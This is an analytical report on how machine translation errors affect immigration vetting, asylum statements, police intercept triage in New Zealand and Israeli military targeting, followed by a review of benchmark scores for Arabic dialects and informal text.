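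Since then the government has widened the checks. In March 2025 it proposed collecting social media account names on immigration forms. CDT's *Comments USCIS Collection of Social Media Handles* (2025) pointed out that the plan would routinely affect people already living in the United States, whereas the State Department's existing collection applied mainly to people abroad. The National Immigration Project (2025) objected that the proposal relied on a vague need for "vetting" and did not distinguish between the legal grounds for refusal or deportation that a post might bear on. Vague grounds make it harder to limit the effects of translation errors, because almost any hostile-sounding phrase might seem relevant.

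The State Department then expanded its own reviews, which from 15 December 2025 covered the online presence of applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and the related H-4 visas for family members, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The government also began re-vetting refugees who had already settled in the country. Global Refuge's *Policies Affecting Refugees in the United States* (2026) dates the first reports of this to November 2025. In a 2026 update, USCIS lists more social media vetting among its recent measures, along with Operation PARRIS, a programme of new background checks, repeat interviews and reviews of refugees' original claims.

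These descriptions show whose accounts officials may examine, but not how officials read posts in languages they don't know. The DHS inventory describes translation features in tools at ICE and Customs and Border Protection, but those entries don't show what USCIS or consular officers use. USCIS and the State Department do not appear to have disclosed which software their officers currently use, when officers must call a linguist, or how often the linguist disagrees with the software. The undated manual that ProPublica reported on in 2019 doesn't establish whether officers still use free websites, or whether the agencies have moved to language models or given more of the work to people.

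### Errors in asylum applicants' own statements

Machine translation can also cause errors in what applicants submit. Asylum applicants or their helpers often can't check the English translation they produce, yet officials treat it as the applicant's own account. In vetting, officials translate the applicant's posts, and the applicant may never see the English.

The report carried by TRT World includes the account of Carlos, a pseudonym for a Brazilian who fled gang activity. Carlos speaks Brazilian Portuguese and cannot read or write. During six months in US immigration detention, he filled out his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, found that the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and contained reversed sentences. She believes his first attempts to get out of detention were rejected because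 of these errors. He was free by May 2020, after they began working together.

The errors are well described, but their effect is less certain. Zuza inferred that the errors caused the rejections, and the report quotes no decision that gives a reason. Carlos had dictated his account, so there may have been no written Portuguese statement to compare with the English.

Zuza belongs to Respond Crisis Translation, a collective that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. Its founder, Ariel Koren, a former Google Translate employee, described errors that turned names into months of the year, gave wrong time frames and confused pronouns. She warned that such errors can lead to unfounded refusals. In another case, she said, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. A Google spokesperson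 responded that the company rigorously tests its translation tool and offers it for free.

Koren also relayed the report's only estimate of how often machine translation causes problems in asylum cases. One of the group's translators, who worked on Afghan asylum cases, had estimated that 40 percent of them had run into such problems. The estimate is a reason to investigate, but it is one person's impression, with no number of cases and no definition of a "problem". A misspelled street name and a reversed account of an attack might both count. The cases are also unlikely to be typical. People may go to a group of human translators because software has already failed them, which would push the figure up. The figure could also be too low, if the translator never compared some of the English statements with what the applicants had originally said.

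To measure what share of asylum files contain critical translation errors, researchers would need a random sample of files, including ones that had caused no trouble. People fluent in the applicants' languages would compare each English statement with the original words, using an agreed definition of a critical error. They would also need to check human translations in the same way, because human translators make mistakes too. The result would not measure what share of applicants were wrongly refused, since an officer may clear up an error at the interview or refuse the case for another reason.

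Translation errors in an applicant's statement can also make vetting more dangerous. The 2017 draft guidance in the Taylor and Rodríguez file counts social media evidence as potentially derogatory if it is inconsistent with an application. Suppose a man fled his town in June, a translation app changes the month to July in his statement, and an officer later finds a post he wrote from another country in June. Even if the officer's translation of the post is perfect, the man will look as if he lied.

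## Records and testimony on police and military use of translated messages

In October 2026, the broadcaster RNZ reported on hundreds of pages of New Zealand police emails and reports about AI translation, obtained under the country's Official Information Act. They cover the 2024 homicide investigation in which detectives first ran OpenAI's Whisper on intercepted calls, the trial that followed, and a later case in which investigators used Google Translate. Most of the concerns in the papers are about confidentiality and broken rules. Pennington, who wrote the story, gives no figure for how often the translations were wrong.

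### How New Zealand police adopted, dropped and readopted Whisper

The first case was the killing of Shulai Wang, whose body was found in a bag at Gulf Harbour, near Auckland, in July 2024. Detectives were in a hurry because they thought several suspects might flee. Whisper did in 10 hours work that would have cost about $50,000 if done by a person, but qualified translators still had to validate anything that became evidence.

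Other teams then began using automated translation, and police staff who transcribed recordings became alarmed about their jobs. The force set up a formal six-month trial in which officers were not to use Whisper on audio in English, Māori or Pacific languages.

By banning English, the rules prohibited the use that officers could check most easily, yet they allowed one that many officers could not check at all. An officer can play an English recording and correct the transcript, but a detective who speaks no Mandarin cannot do that with a Mandarin call. Pennington does not explain the ban, which may have had more to do with the transcribers' jobs than with accuracy.

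Officers broke the trial's rules many times, according to an end-of-trial evaluation. Investigators in the Waikato region also used AI to produce a document for disclosure in legal proceedings, although the papers repeatedly warn against using AI for evidence. The force's High Tech Crime Group had said early on that it lacked the resources to monitor compliance. Detective Inspector Stu Mills, who manages intercept and technology operations, called the breaches "unfortunate but not unexpected" given the pressure on investigators. He warned that without a permanent approved tool, investigators would turn to unsecured translation platforms.

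Police nevertheless stopped using Whisper in March 2025. They allowed a few exceptions, each requiring three approvals. Several of these were again for English and covered hundreds of prison phone calls.

The force adopted a new policy on generative AI in the same month. Andrew Chen, the force's chief adviser on technology assurance, set out its main points in his slides, *Acceptable Use of Generative AI* (Chen, 2025). The slides record a "blanket ban" on generative AI since May 2023. It is unclear how the Whisper trial fitted with that ban. The slides do not mention Whisper, and police may not have counted it as generative AI at the time.

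The new policy replaced the ban with a separate evaluation of each tool. It requires user training, labelling and an audit every six months, and prohibits using generative AI output in any court context. Labels could help with translation if they stay attached to the English text as it moves between files, because an officer may not otherwise realize that software wrote it. The policy also holds people accountable for how they use the output, which may make detectives more careful but does not enable a detective who cannot read Mandarin to check a translation from it.

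Investigators kept pressing for access to the translator. In July 2025 a detective constable complained that approval was hard to get, and a manager in the High Tech Crime Group protested about "constant change" in the rules. By October 2025 police were building the translator into Cellebrite, the software they already used to extract phone data. This should make investigators less tempted to upload evidence elsewhere, but it does not make the translations more accurate.

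Whisper has apparently been widely available to officers since then. Chen had described audits, but Pennington found it unclear how police audit its use. Police declined an interview but later said they continually assess how to use emerging technology lawfully and securely (Pennington, 2026, *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*). New Zealand Police also consulted their outside expert panel about automated transcription and published a paper on the panel's advice in November 2026.

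### The 350,000 lines in Google Translate

Mills's warning about unsecured platforms proved correct. Investigators used Google Translate to grade 350,000 lines of WeChat material for the translators, in what Pennington says was probably a financial case in 2025. The investigators warned in an email that without grading, the investigation might end up "running for years damaging the police's reputation".

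Their point about the time was reasonable. If a translator took 10 seconds to read and judge each line, 350,000 lines would take about 970 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work.

Pennington calls the lines audio, and the investigators expected the translators to transcribe audio files later. Software may therefore have transcribed voice messages before Google translated the text, so the English could contain errors from both steps. If the lines were typed messages, only the translation could have introduced errors.

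A police report objected that such uploads risked "exposing confidential information". A secure translator would have removed that risk, but investigators could still have graded messages wrongly.

Suppose a suspect had written 今晚帮我跑分. The last two characters, *pǎofēn* (literally "run points"), are an ordinary term for testing how fast a phone is and slang for moving criminal money through other people's bank accounts. If the software produced "Help me run a benchmark tonight", a detective looking for money laundering would probably take it for a chat about gadgets and grade it as unimportant, so the translators would never see it.

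Investigators could reduce this risk by asking a translator for a list of Chinese terms that money launderers use, then searching the original text for them. A search for 跑分 would find the message however Google had translated it. It would also turn up conversations about phones, but a translator could dismiss those quickly. The search would miss any slang that the translator had left off the list.

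### What triage gains and what it loses

Machine-translation triage looks best when linguists would otherwise read very little. A hypothetical inquiry has 2,500 calls, about as many as the homicide inquiry, and 50 of them are important. Suppose machine translation makes 10% of the important calls look unimportant and 2% of the harmless calls look suspicious, and that detectives otherwise judge the English correctly.

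| | Important calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectives pass the call to a linguist | 45 | 49 | 94 |
| No linguist hears the call | 5 | 2,401 | 2,406 |
| Total | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |

The linguists would hear only 94 of the 2,500 calls, fewer than 4%. If all 2,500 would take them 750 hours, as estimated for the homicide calls, these 94 would take about 28. They would confirm 45 of the 50 important calls and clear the 49 harmless ones, including any in which the software had invented a threat. In 28 hours of calls picked at random, they would expect to find about two important ones. Detectives could do better than random selection without any translation, because they know who called whom and when, but they would have to choose extremely well to find 45.

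The harm comes from the five important calls that no linguist hears, which later checks on the evidence cannot recover. The failure would also be hard to notice, because a linguist would have validated every translation in the evidence file. An auditor who read only that file would find no errors and might conclude that the software had worked perfectly.

Police could ask linguists to check a random sample of the rejected calls. In this example, a sample of 100 would have only about a 19% chance of including any of the five. Checking it would take about 30 hours, roughly doubling the linguists' work. Sampling is better for detecting software that fails often than for finding a particular missed call.

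The error rates in the example are made up, and the case for triage depends on the real ones. If the software missed half of the important calls, detectives would still find far more of them than they would by picking calls at random. But an investigator who assumed the unread calls were harmless would be badly mistaken.

New Zealand police could have measured one of these rates by having the translators who were already validating evidence record how often Whisper got a call wrong. That would have covered only the calls that detectives selected. To find out how many important calls triage misses, an agency has to run the software on a collection of recordings that linguists have translated in full, including the unimportant ones.

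The United Kingdom's Ministry of Justice tested models from several leading AI providers against human translations to see whether the models could cope with operational recordings, which may contain slang, poor sound and people talking over one another. Its account of the project, *Using AI to analyse foreign-language audio* (2026), reports no scores but concludes that tools with good results on standard benchmarks do not always perform as well on complex operational material. A supplier's published accuracy figure is therefore a poor substitute for a test on an agency's own recordings.

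Intelligence agencies also use AI for triage. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarizes a classified review of New Zealand's two intelligence agencies. Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General who oversees them, was reassured to find that neither had relied on AI outputs for decisions. They had used AI to speed up work such as triaging large or complex data "for further human analysis".

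But triage also determines what people will not analyse. Horsley had the impression that staff at both agencies understood the need for a person to verify what the software produces, but this helps only with the material that reaches them. His public summary omits technical details and does not mention translation, so it is unclear whether either agency sorts foreign-language messages this way. He also found that the agencies' documents could describe the risks of their AI systems better, although he thought this was improving.

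### Arabic-speaking checkers in the Israeli military

The Israeli military told the Associated Press (AP) that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review "any phone conversation translated from Arabic or intelligence used in identifying a target". This could mean every translated call or only the calls that help to identify a target. Under the narrower reading, a call that software mistranslated as harmless might not be reviewed, as in New Zealand. It is also unclear whether the officer has to listen to the recording or may rely on a transcript.

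For its February 2025 investigation, the AP obtained internal documents and spoke to six people who were serving or had served in the Israeli army, three of them intelligence officers in the reserves. The full text includes an example from the officer whose account of targeting mistakes also appears in the shorter version by Mednick and colleagues.

According to the officer, the Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is also the word for "payment". The software once chose the wrong meaning. The person verifying the translation did not notice at first, and the error could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer caught it, but said he was there only by chance.

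This was a critical error in a common word, and it involved no slang or unusual dialect. If the checker knew Arabic, as the rule requires, that was not enough to catch it. One possible reason is that the translation gave a correct meaning of the word, but not the one the speakers intended. A checker who compared the two texts word by word would have found nothing wrong. To spot the error, the checker had to consider which meaning fitted the conversation, and someone who expects to find weapons may not do that.

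The opposite error would probably be harder to catch. If a fighter asked for a grip and the software translated the word as "payment", the call would seem to be about ordinary business, and reviewers would have little reason to look at it again.

People who check translations also need enough time to do it. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 2023. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer for the Israeli military, said that reviewing and approving a single airstrike used to take up to 20 people a day or more, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. He was describing reviews of whole strikes, and the AP doesn't report the translation checkers' workload. But if translated calls are used in deciding on those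 strikes, the checkers probably face similar time pressure.

Mimran also thought some people might be afraid to contradict the machine in case they were wrong. The intelligence officer also worried that young colleagues, some under 20, had to find targets quickly and might jump to conclusions.

A wrong translation may become harder to notice once it contributes to a score. Lavender, one of the military's targeting systems, ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. An officer who had used it told the AP that the ranking draws on intercepted phone calls and other information, such as family ties. The AP does not report whether Lavender uses the original Arabic or a translation. If it uses translations, one wrong word could raise a person's score, and an officer who saw only the score would have no translated text to check.

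The testimony about translation mistakes is specific, but it comes from a single anonymous officer. The AP does not report how many such mistakes he saw, and it does not link any strike to a mistranslation. In the payment case, he described what could have happened. The military declined to answer detailed questions about its use of commercial AI and maintains that its AI tools produce targets faster without losing accuracy. The internal data show heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models but do not specify which ones, so the software that confused the grip with a payment is unknown.

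### Mistakes that may not have involved translation software

The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza, but the military's system had treated the people listed in it as potential militants. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in those people's files, and the officer said they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake.

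The AP does not attribute this mistake to translation. The system may have translated the title correctly and still misclassified the list, or it may have processed the Arabic directly. In either case, an Arabic reader had a good chance of recognizing the exam list, but only after opening the file.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Israeli military had built an Arabic-language chatbot to help analyse messages and other text. It sometimes missed modern slang, and officers who knew the dialects had to correct it. Such a chatbot can get a message wrong without producing a full translation to compare with the original. Its users see one answer about many messages, so they may not know which message caused the error.

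In November 2023 the Israeli military's spokesman publicly pointed to a calendar on the wall of a children's hospital in Gaza and called it a "guardian list" on which militants had written their names for guard shifts. The words he described as names were the days of the week in Arabic.

The incident is weak evidence about machine translation because it is unclear whether the military used translation software on the calendar. Such software normally translates common words like the days of the week correctly, so a person may have misread the sheet or guessed at its meaning. Arabic speakers noticed the mistake because the military had released the video, but they rarely see the messages that an agency intercepts.

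## Measured error rates for dialects, slang and informal spelling

Language models are better at translating Arabic dialects into English than at writing those dialects, but they translate Moroccan, Tunisian and Mauritanian Arabic much worse than Egyptian or Syrian. Researchers mostly report these results as average scores, which an agency cannot use to work out what share of messages its officials would misread.

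### How researchers score translations

Evaluators judge a translation on fluency, which is how well formed the output is in the reader's language, and adequacy, which is how much of the source text's meaning it contains. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 1993 paper. A fluent error is high in fluency and low in adequacy.

The cheapest scores compare the output with a reference, which is a translation that a person made in advance. BLEU, the best known, checks how many of the output's words appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

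BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that match the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that match, and so on. BP lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100.

Suppose a refugee wrote "Nunca les pagué el dinero" and the reference translation is "I never paid them the money." If the software returned "I paid them the money", its BLEU score would be about 58, which is very high, even though it means the opposite. All five words match the reference, as do three of the four two-word runs, two of the three three-word runs and one of the two four-word runs. The score of 58 includes a penalty for being shorter than the reference. "They got no cash from me" is roughly right but would score zero, because it shares no words with the reference.

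Researchers who study dialects often use two scores similar to BLEU. spBLEU matches fragments of words, and chrF matches short runs of letters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns some credit. A BLEU score of 20 and an spBLEU score of 20 do not indicate the same quality.

Learned metrics are neural networks that predict how a human judge would rate a translation. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, found that one of them, COMET, worked badly on translations into Arabic dialects. It gave higher scores to standard Arabic than to the requested dialect, partly because users cannot specify which variety they want. This problem doesn't arise when the output is English. But some versions of COMET score a translation directly against the original message, without a reference translation, so they may get the same dialect word wrong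 as the translation software. El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues (2026), in *Alexandria*, left such metrics out of their tests because they considered them unreliable for dialectal Arabic.

Human annotation is slower than automatic scoring but more informative. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems. Professional annotators marked the stretches of text that were wrong, and for two language pairs they also classified each error. The organizers had already released a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics, which the human ranking was to replace. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which presented that provisional ranking, warned that automatic metrics might favour systems that produce several candidate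 translations and use a metric to choose between them.

People also disagree about how well a translation keeps the meaning. El Mekki and colleagues had pairs of native speakers rate this for translations into their dialect and measured their agreement at 0.45, where 1 would be complete agreement. Software is not yet a good substitute for these raters. In a 2026 competition, the best program for finding and classifying errors in translations into Arabic dialects scored 49.8 out of 100 (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, *AlexandriaX 2026*, 2026).

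### Why an average score is not the share of messages misread

Jon and colleagues had 100 translations from English into Egyptian Arabic checked by hand for each of four language models. The results show how widely scores for the same model can vary between measures, but not how well the models translate from Egyptian Arabic.

| Model | BLEU, all varieties of Arabic | Accuracy rating out of 100, Egyptian | Errors in meaning, Egyptian |
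|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 25.4 | 94.6 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.0 | 96.3 | 17 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 11.1 | 93.4 | 26 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 7.0 | 93.0 | 13 |

The last column adds up mistranslations, overly literal translations and invented content. A sentence can contain more than one error.

EuroLLM's BLEU score is less than a third of that of Jais-2, a model built for Arabic, yet their accuracy ratings differ by less than two points. EuroLLM usually conveyed the meaning but wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, so its words did not match the references. A BLEU score of 7 therefore does not mean that 93% of the sentences were wrong.

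The accuracy rating is an average across sentences, so it doesn't show what percentage of them were correct. An average of 93 could mean that every sentence had a small flaw, or that 93 out of 100 were perfect and seven were worthless. Officials would be much safer with the first system. Command R made twice as many errors in meaning as EuroLLM but received a slightly higher rating, presumably because its errors were less serious on average.

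Even a count of errors in meaning would overstate the number of bad decisions. For example, the annotators found a literal translation that turned the "around" in "around here" into the Arabic for "approximately", an error that would seldom change what an official did. To estimate the risk, an agency would need to know what share of messages in each dialect contain a critical error when translated into the language its officials read.

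### Arabic dialects into English

Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic and use dialects for most everyday conversation. The main dialect groups are Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories), Gulf, and Maghrebi (North Africa west of Egypt). These dialects can differ greatly. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which Moroccans and Egyptians understand each other about as well as Spanish and Romanian speakers do.

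The broadest recent test is Alexandria, published in January 2026. It contains about 107,000 conversational turns from 13 Arab countries, on subjects including health care, farming and legal matters. El Mekki and colleagues tested 24 language models on roughly 1,100 turns per country. For their main results, they gave each model the earlier turns of the conversation as context.

The models consistently scored higher when translating into English than out of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best in both directions. Scores were generally highest for Egyptian Arabic and the Levantine dialects of Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, and lowest for the Maghrebi dialects, with Mauritanian at the bottom. The ranking doesn't give an error rate, but it suggests that an agency has more reason to doubt a machine translation of a message in Mauritanian Arabic than one in Egyptian Arabic.

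Several features of the test probably make it easier than an agency's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the conversations in English, and native speakers, mainly graduate students, then translated them into their own dialects. Software translating into English is therefore translating a translation, and its output is compared with Gemini's original wording. That may favour the Gemini models, which are likely to phrase things similarly. Reviewers also corrected typos and punctuation, which nobody does for an intercepted message.

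The choice of reference translation can also lower the scores of good translations. The researchers instructed Gemini to write "God willing" instead of "inshallah", so a model that kept "inshallah" would lose marks for a word that most officials who handle Arabic cases would understand.

In a study published in November 2026, Jon and colleagues tested models on MADAR, a test set covering standard Arabic and 15 national dialects. They found that most models could produce high-quality English from dialectal Arabic, and Jais-2-70B scored best on every variety. But MADAR consists largely of short travel phrases, such as "How much is the breakfast?", and its entries average about six words. The models' training data may also have included the test set, in which case high scores would partly reflect memorization. The researchers add that scores for translation into English may be higher partly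 because English has simpler word forms, which makes exact matches more likely.

Robinson and colleagues had found the same difference between directions in December 2024, with nine models and eight dialects. They used translation into English to test whether a model understood the dialect. GPT-4o and Command R+ tended to do best. Half of the translation material came from FLORES-200, a set of sentences from wiki sites. According to work that El Mekki and colleagues cite, the Moroccan part of the FLORES benchmarks is essentially standard Arabic, so a good score on it may be weak evidence of how well software translates a chat between Moroccans.

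Translation scores for a dialect and the standard language are hard to compare if each has its own reference translations. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. People adapted more than 3,000 of them into Syrian, Egyptian, Emirati, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, and the researchers tested 19 openly available models on them. The models did substantially worse than on the same questions in standard Arabic or English. The study did not test translation, but a model that misunderstands a question in Moroccan Arabic could easily mistranslate it too.

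### Why scores for translation into Arabic mislead

Officials need translations into English, but much of the testing covers other directions. AlexandriaX was the first shared task, or organized competition, on dialectal Arabic translation. Its three tasks were translating English into dialects, translating one dialect into another, and finding errors in translations from English. None involved translating a dialect into English.

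Jon and colleagues give BLEU scores for GPT-4.1-mini translating MADAR from English into Arabic. They ran it once asking only for Arabic and once naming the dialect.

| Variety | Asked for "Arabic" | Asked for the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian (Levantine) | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Lebanese (Levantine) | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Saudi (Gulf) | 9.5 | 16.1 |
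| Qatari (Gulf) | 6.6 | 14.0 |
| Moroccan (Maghrebi) | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian (Maghrebi) | 2.6 | 7.6 |

The Egyptian score almost quadrupled because the researchers changed a few words in the instruction. The model could process the English equally well both times. In the first run it presumably produced something close to standard Arabic, which many Egyptians could read but which does not match the Egyptian reference translations. An agency would be wrong to conclude from the score of 6.0 that the software could not handle Egyptian Arabic.

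The table also does not measure the gap between dialects and the standard language. When the dialect is named, Egyptian and Syrian score higher than standard Arabic. This is probably because the references for standard Arabic happen to use different wording from the model's, not because the model writes better Egyptian than standard Arabic. The low Maghrebi scores are more convincing because they agree with the results for translation into English.

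AlexandriaX also shows that a system with a low score can do little better than leaving the text unchanged. In the task of translating banking questions between dialects, the organizers scored 12.8 on spBLEU by copying each question word for word. One team's translation system scored 14.1, and the winner scored 28.4.

### Kurdish, Pashto, Tigrinya and Haitian Creole

Arabic results are a poor guide to some of the other languages officials encounter. Arabic dialects share many words with Standard Arabic, and translation software can draw on the enormous amount of text written in it. Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French but spells it very differently, so French text helps less directly. Tigrinya and Pashto each need their own tests.

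A single score for a language can hide differences within it. "Kurdish" includes Kurmanji, usually written in Latin letters, and Sorani, usually written in Arabic letters, and software could translate one well and the other badly. *DIALECTBENCH* (2024) shows a better way to report results. It covers dialects of many languages and, for Italy, maps BLEU scores by region. Before using a product on Kurdish messages, an agency could ask the supplier for separate Kurmanji and Sorani scores.

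### Slang, misspelling and mixed languages

Tests of informal text usually combine several difficulties. The best-known older test is *MTNT* (2018), a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) describes a competition that used MTNT and covered translation between English and French and between English and Japanese, in both directions. Its French examples include "tant" (so much) where the writer meant "temps" (time), "chais pas" for "je ne sais pas" (I don't know) and "mdr", the French equivalent of "lol". Some comments mix languages, as in "C'est trop mainstream".

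*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) compared several systems on MTNT and found that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, did better than the specialized translation systems. OPUS, an older kind of translation model, did worst. But MTNT has no cleaned-up version of its comments, so researchers can't tell whether spelling, slang or the subject caused a bad score.

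MTNT may also be tidier than many private chats. The same paper cites an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in one part of MTNT are misspelled. If the misspellings were spread evenly, more than two-thirds of 15-word comments would contain none.

Later collections help with some of these problems. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) describes four. RoCS-MT contains 1,922 sentences from Reddit, each with a version in standard spelling, so researchers can translate both and measure the effect of informal spelling. But its sentences are translated from English into other languages. Two of the other collections have translations into English. MMTC has Twitter posts in 13 languages, and PFSMB has French posts from Facebook, Twitter and forums about video games and health. The main test set of PFSMB has only 777 lines, which is enough to calculate an average but too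 few to measure errors on any particular slang term.

General tests may be worst at measuring errors on slang. A test set can contain hundreds of misspellings that software handles easily and only a few slang terms that it gets wrong, so the average will still look good. Slang also changes, and it can be specific to one trade or city. A model that translates "mdr" correctly may still fail to translate a word that money launderers in Auckland use for testing a phone.

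El Mekki and colleagues compared Alexandria sentences with and without words in Latin letters, which are usually English or French terms. Average spBLEU was lower for the mixed sentences in Egyptian (21.9, against 27.9 for the others), Moroccan (16.3 against 20.8) and Tunisian (19.4 against 24.4), but slightly higher in Syrian and Saudi. However, the software was translating from English into the dialect, so it had to predict where a Moroccan would switch to French. An official's software translates from the mixed sentence, and a familiar English word in it might make the translation easier.

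Many Arabic speakers type their dialect in Latin letters, using numerals for sounds that those letters lack, so that صباح الخير (good morning) becomes something like "saba7 el 5eir". Alexandria's translators had to write in Arabic script and could use Latin letters only for borrowed words, so high scores on Alexandria don't show that a model can read an Arabic chat typed this way.

### Why software gets such text wrong

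Most Arabic resources for training and testing software have focused on the standard language, but the dialects often use quite different words. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, the standard, Egyptian and Jordanian Arabic versions of "I want to tell you something very good" have no words in common. "I want" is أريد in the standard language, عايز in Egyptian and بدي in Jordanian. Software trained only on news and official documents would have to guess almost everything in the Egyptian sentence.

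El Mekki and colleagues estimated this distance by comparing the words in dialect translations with those in standard Arabic ones. The overlap was 0.23 for Saudi and 0.10 for Moroccan. Sentences closer to standard Arabic also tended to score higher, although the relationship was moderate and was again for translation from English. In speech, pronunciation adds to the distance. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) measures how much the vowels in dialects of Arabic and Spanish differ from those of the standard language. Such differences may also cause errors in speech recognition.

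The AlexandriaX results show that a little dialect data can help. The organizers left Libyan and Sudanese Arabic out of the training data but included them in the final test. El Mekki and colleagues report that the winning team in the track that limited model size handled these two dialects with a component trained on a small set of released examples. Its average over all 13 dialects rose from 29.6 to 30.4 spBLEU. If the other 11 scores stayed the same, the two dialects gained more than five points each on average. Another team added older collections of dialect text, including MADAR, but its overall score fell and it improved only on Libyan and Moroccan.

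Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so people may write the same word in several ways. This makes the shortage of data worse, because each spelling appears less often in the training text. A neural system, which works with fragments of words, may also mistake an unfamiliar spelling for part of another word. *PheMT* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which very small changes to clean text sharply reduced translation quality, and training on text with similar mistakes lessened the effect.

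Translating through English adds another chance of error. Suppose software keeps the meaning of 95% of messages when translating a dialect into English, and 95% when translating the English into Hebrew. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, about 90% of messages will reach the Hebrew reader with their meaning intact. Even translation between two kinds of Arabic can go through English. For one experiment in *DialectalArabicMMLU*, researchers used Google's translation service to translate dialect questions into English and then into standard Arabic.

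Robinson and colleagues found that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, can make it less likely to write in dialect. One of them needed 14 turns of conversation to get GPT-4o to answer properly in Egyptian Arabic. This widely cited cause of dialect errors matters less to officials, because a model that replies in standard Arabic may still have interpreted the Egyptian correctly.

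### How far language models have narrowed the gap

The best direct comparison with an older system tests translation from English into the dialects. El Mekki and colleagues compared language models with NLLB-200, a specialized translation model from 2022, on single turns from Alexandria. These are the spBLEU scores for NLLB-200 and Command A, a 2025 language model, when neither had any information about the speakers.

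| Model | Egyptian | Syrian | Saudi | Moroccan | Tunisian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 17.2 | 22.2 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Command A | 28.8 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.6 | 23.9 |

Command A scored higher on every dialect, and the Tunisian score moved closer to the Egyptian score. The Moroccan score rose from 57% of the Egyptian score to 65%, but the gap between them grew from about 7 points to 10.

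Larger commercial models may translate dialects better. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), GPT-5 translated between standard Arabic and dialects and scored 4.9 out of 5 for adequacy on both Gulf and Levantine. The best Arabic-specialized model scored 4.2 on Gulf. However, a language model gave these ratings, and it may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. Reasoning before answering has so far improved translation into English only slightly. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's average on Alexandria by about 0.4 points and generally did not help the other two models that El Mekki and colleagues tried.

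Officials may not be using the models that score best. Police who keep evidence off outside services, as New Zealand's rules require, may have to run a smaller model on their own computers. Jon and colleagues tested models translating English into Arabic, and the large version of Jais-2 scored 25.4 BLEU while the small version scored 14.5. Models differed less when translating into English, so the loss for officials would probably be smaller, but an agency would have to test the version it had installed to find out.

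## Measured errors that add or remove a threat

Most translation errors make no difference to a threat review. If software turns "See you at the station at six" into "We see us at the station at six", the official can still tell that the message is about meeting at the station at six. The errors that matter make a harmless message look threatening or a threatening one look harmless. Researchers have counted these errors far less often than they have calculated average scores for translation quality.

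The 2021 round of WMT included a competition on detecting critical errors, which professional translators had marked in machine translations of English Wikipedia comments. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* lists "deviation in toxicity" first, meaning that a translation adds or removes hate, violence or profanity. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) gives wrong appointment times, wrong sums in contracts and invented profanity as further examples. Some of the Wikipedia comments came from a collection built to train abuse-detection software, so the share of critical errors among them would not apply to ordinary posts.

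Research has concentrated on abuse that translation adds. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, defines both added and deleted toxicity but focuses on added toxicity, partly because users of machine translation seem to mind it more. That focus makes sense for a social network, where a translation may insult users. In a threat review, deleted toxicity can mean a missed threat, and there is much less data on it.

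### Abuse that the author did not write

The largest count of abuse added by machine translation is from 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a version of NLLB-200 to translate about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages. They built the sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", from templates about identity. They then searched the translations for words on lists of profanity, insults and hate terms. None of the English sentences contained a listed word.

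The share of translations with a listed word ranged from 0% to 5%, and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The maximum is 5% partly because the researchers excluded languages above that rate, judging their word lists faulty. Native speakers checked every hit in eight languages or scripts. They confirmed all 1,827 hits in Spanish, about 0.4% of the sentences, and found real added abuse in about 1% of the Kinyarwanda sentences. In Simplified Chinese, however, 29 of the 49 hits were false.

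The templates strongly affected these rates. In the same languages, the checkers confirmed only five cases of added abuse in ordinary sentences from the FLORES collection, four of them in Kinyarwanda.

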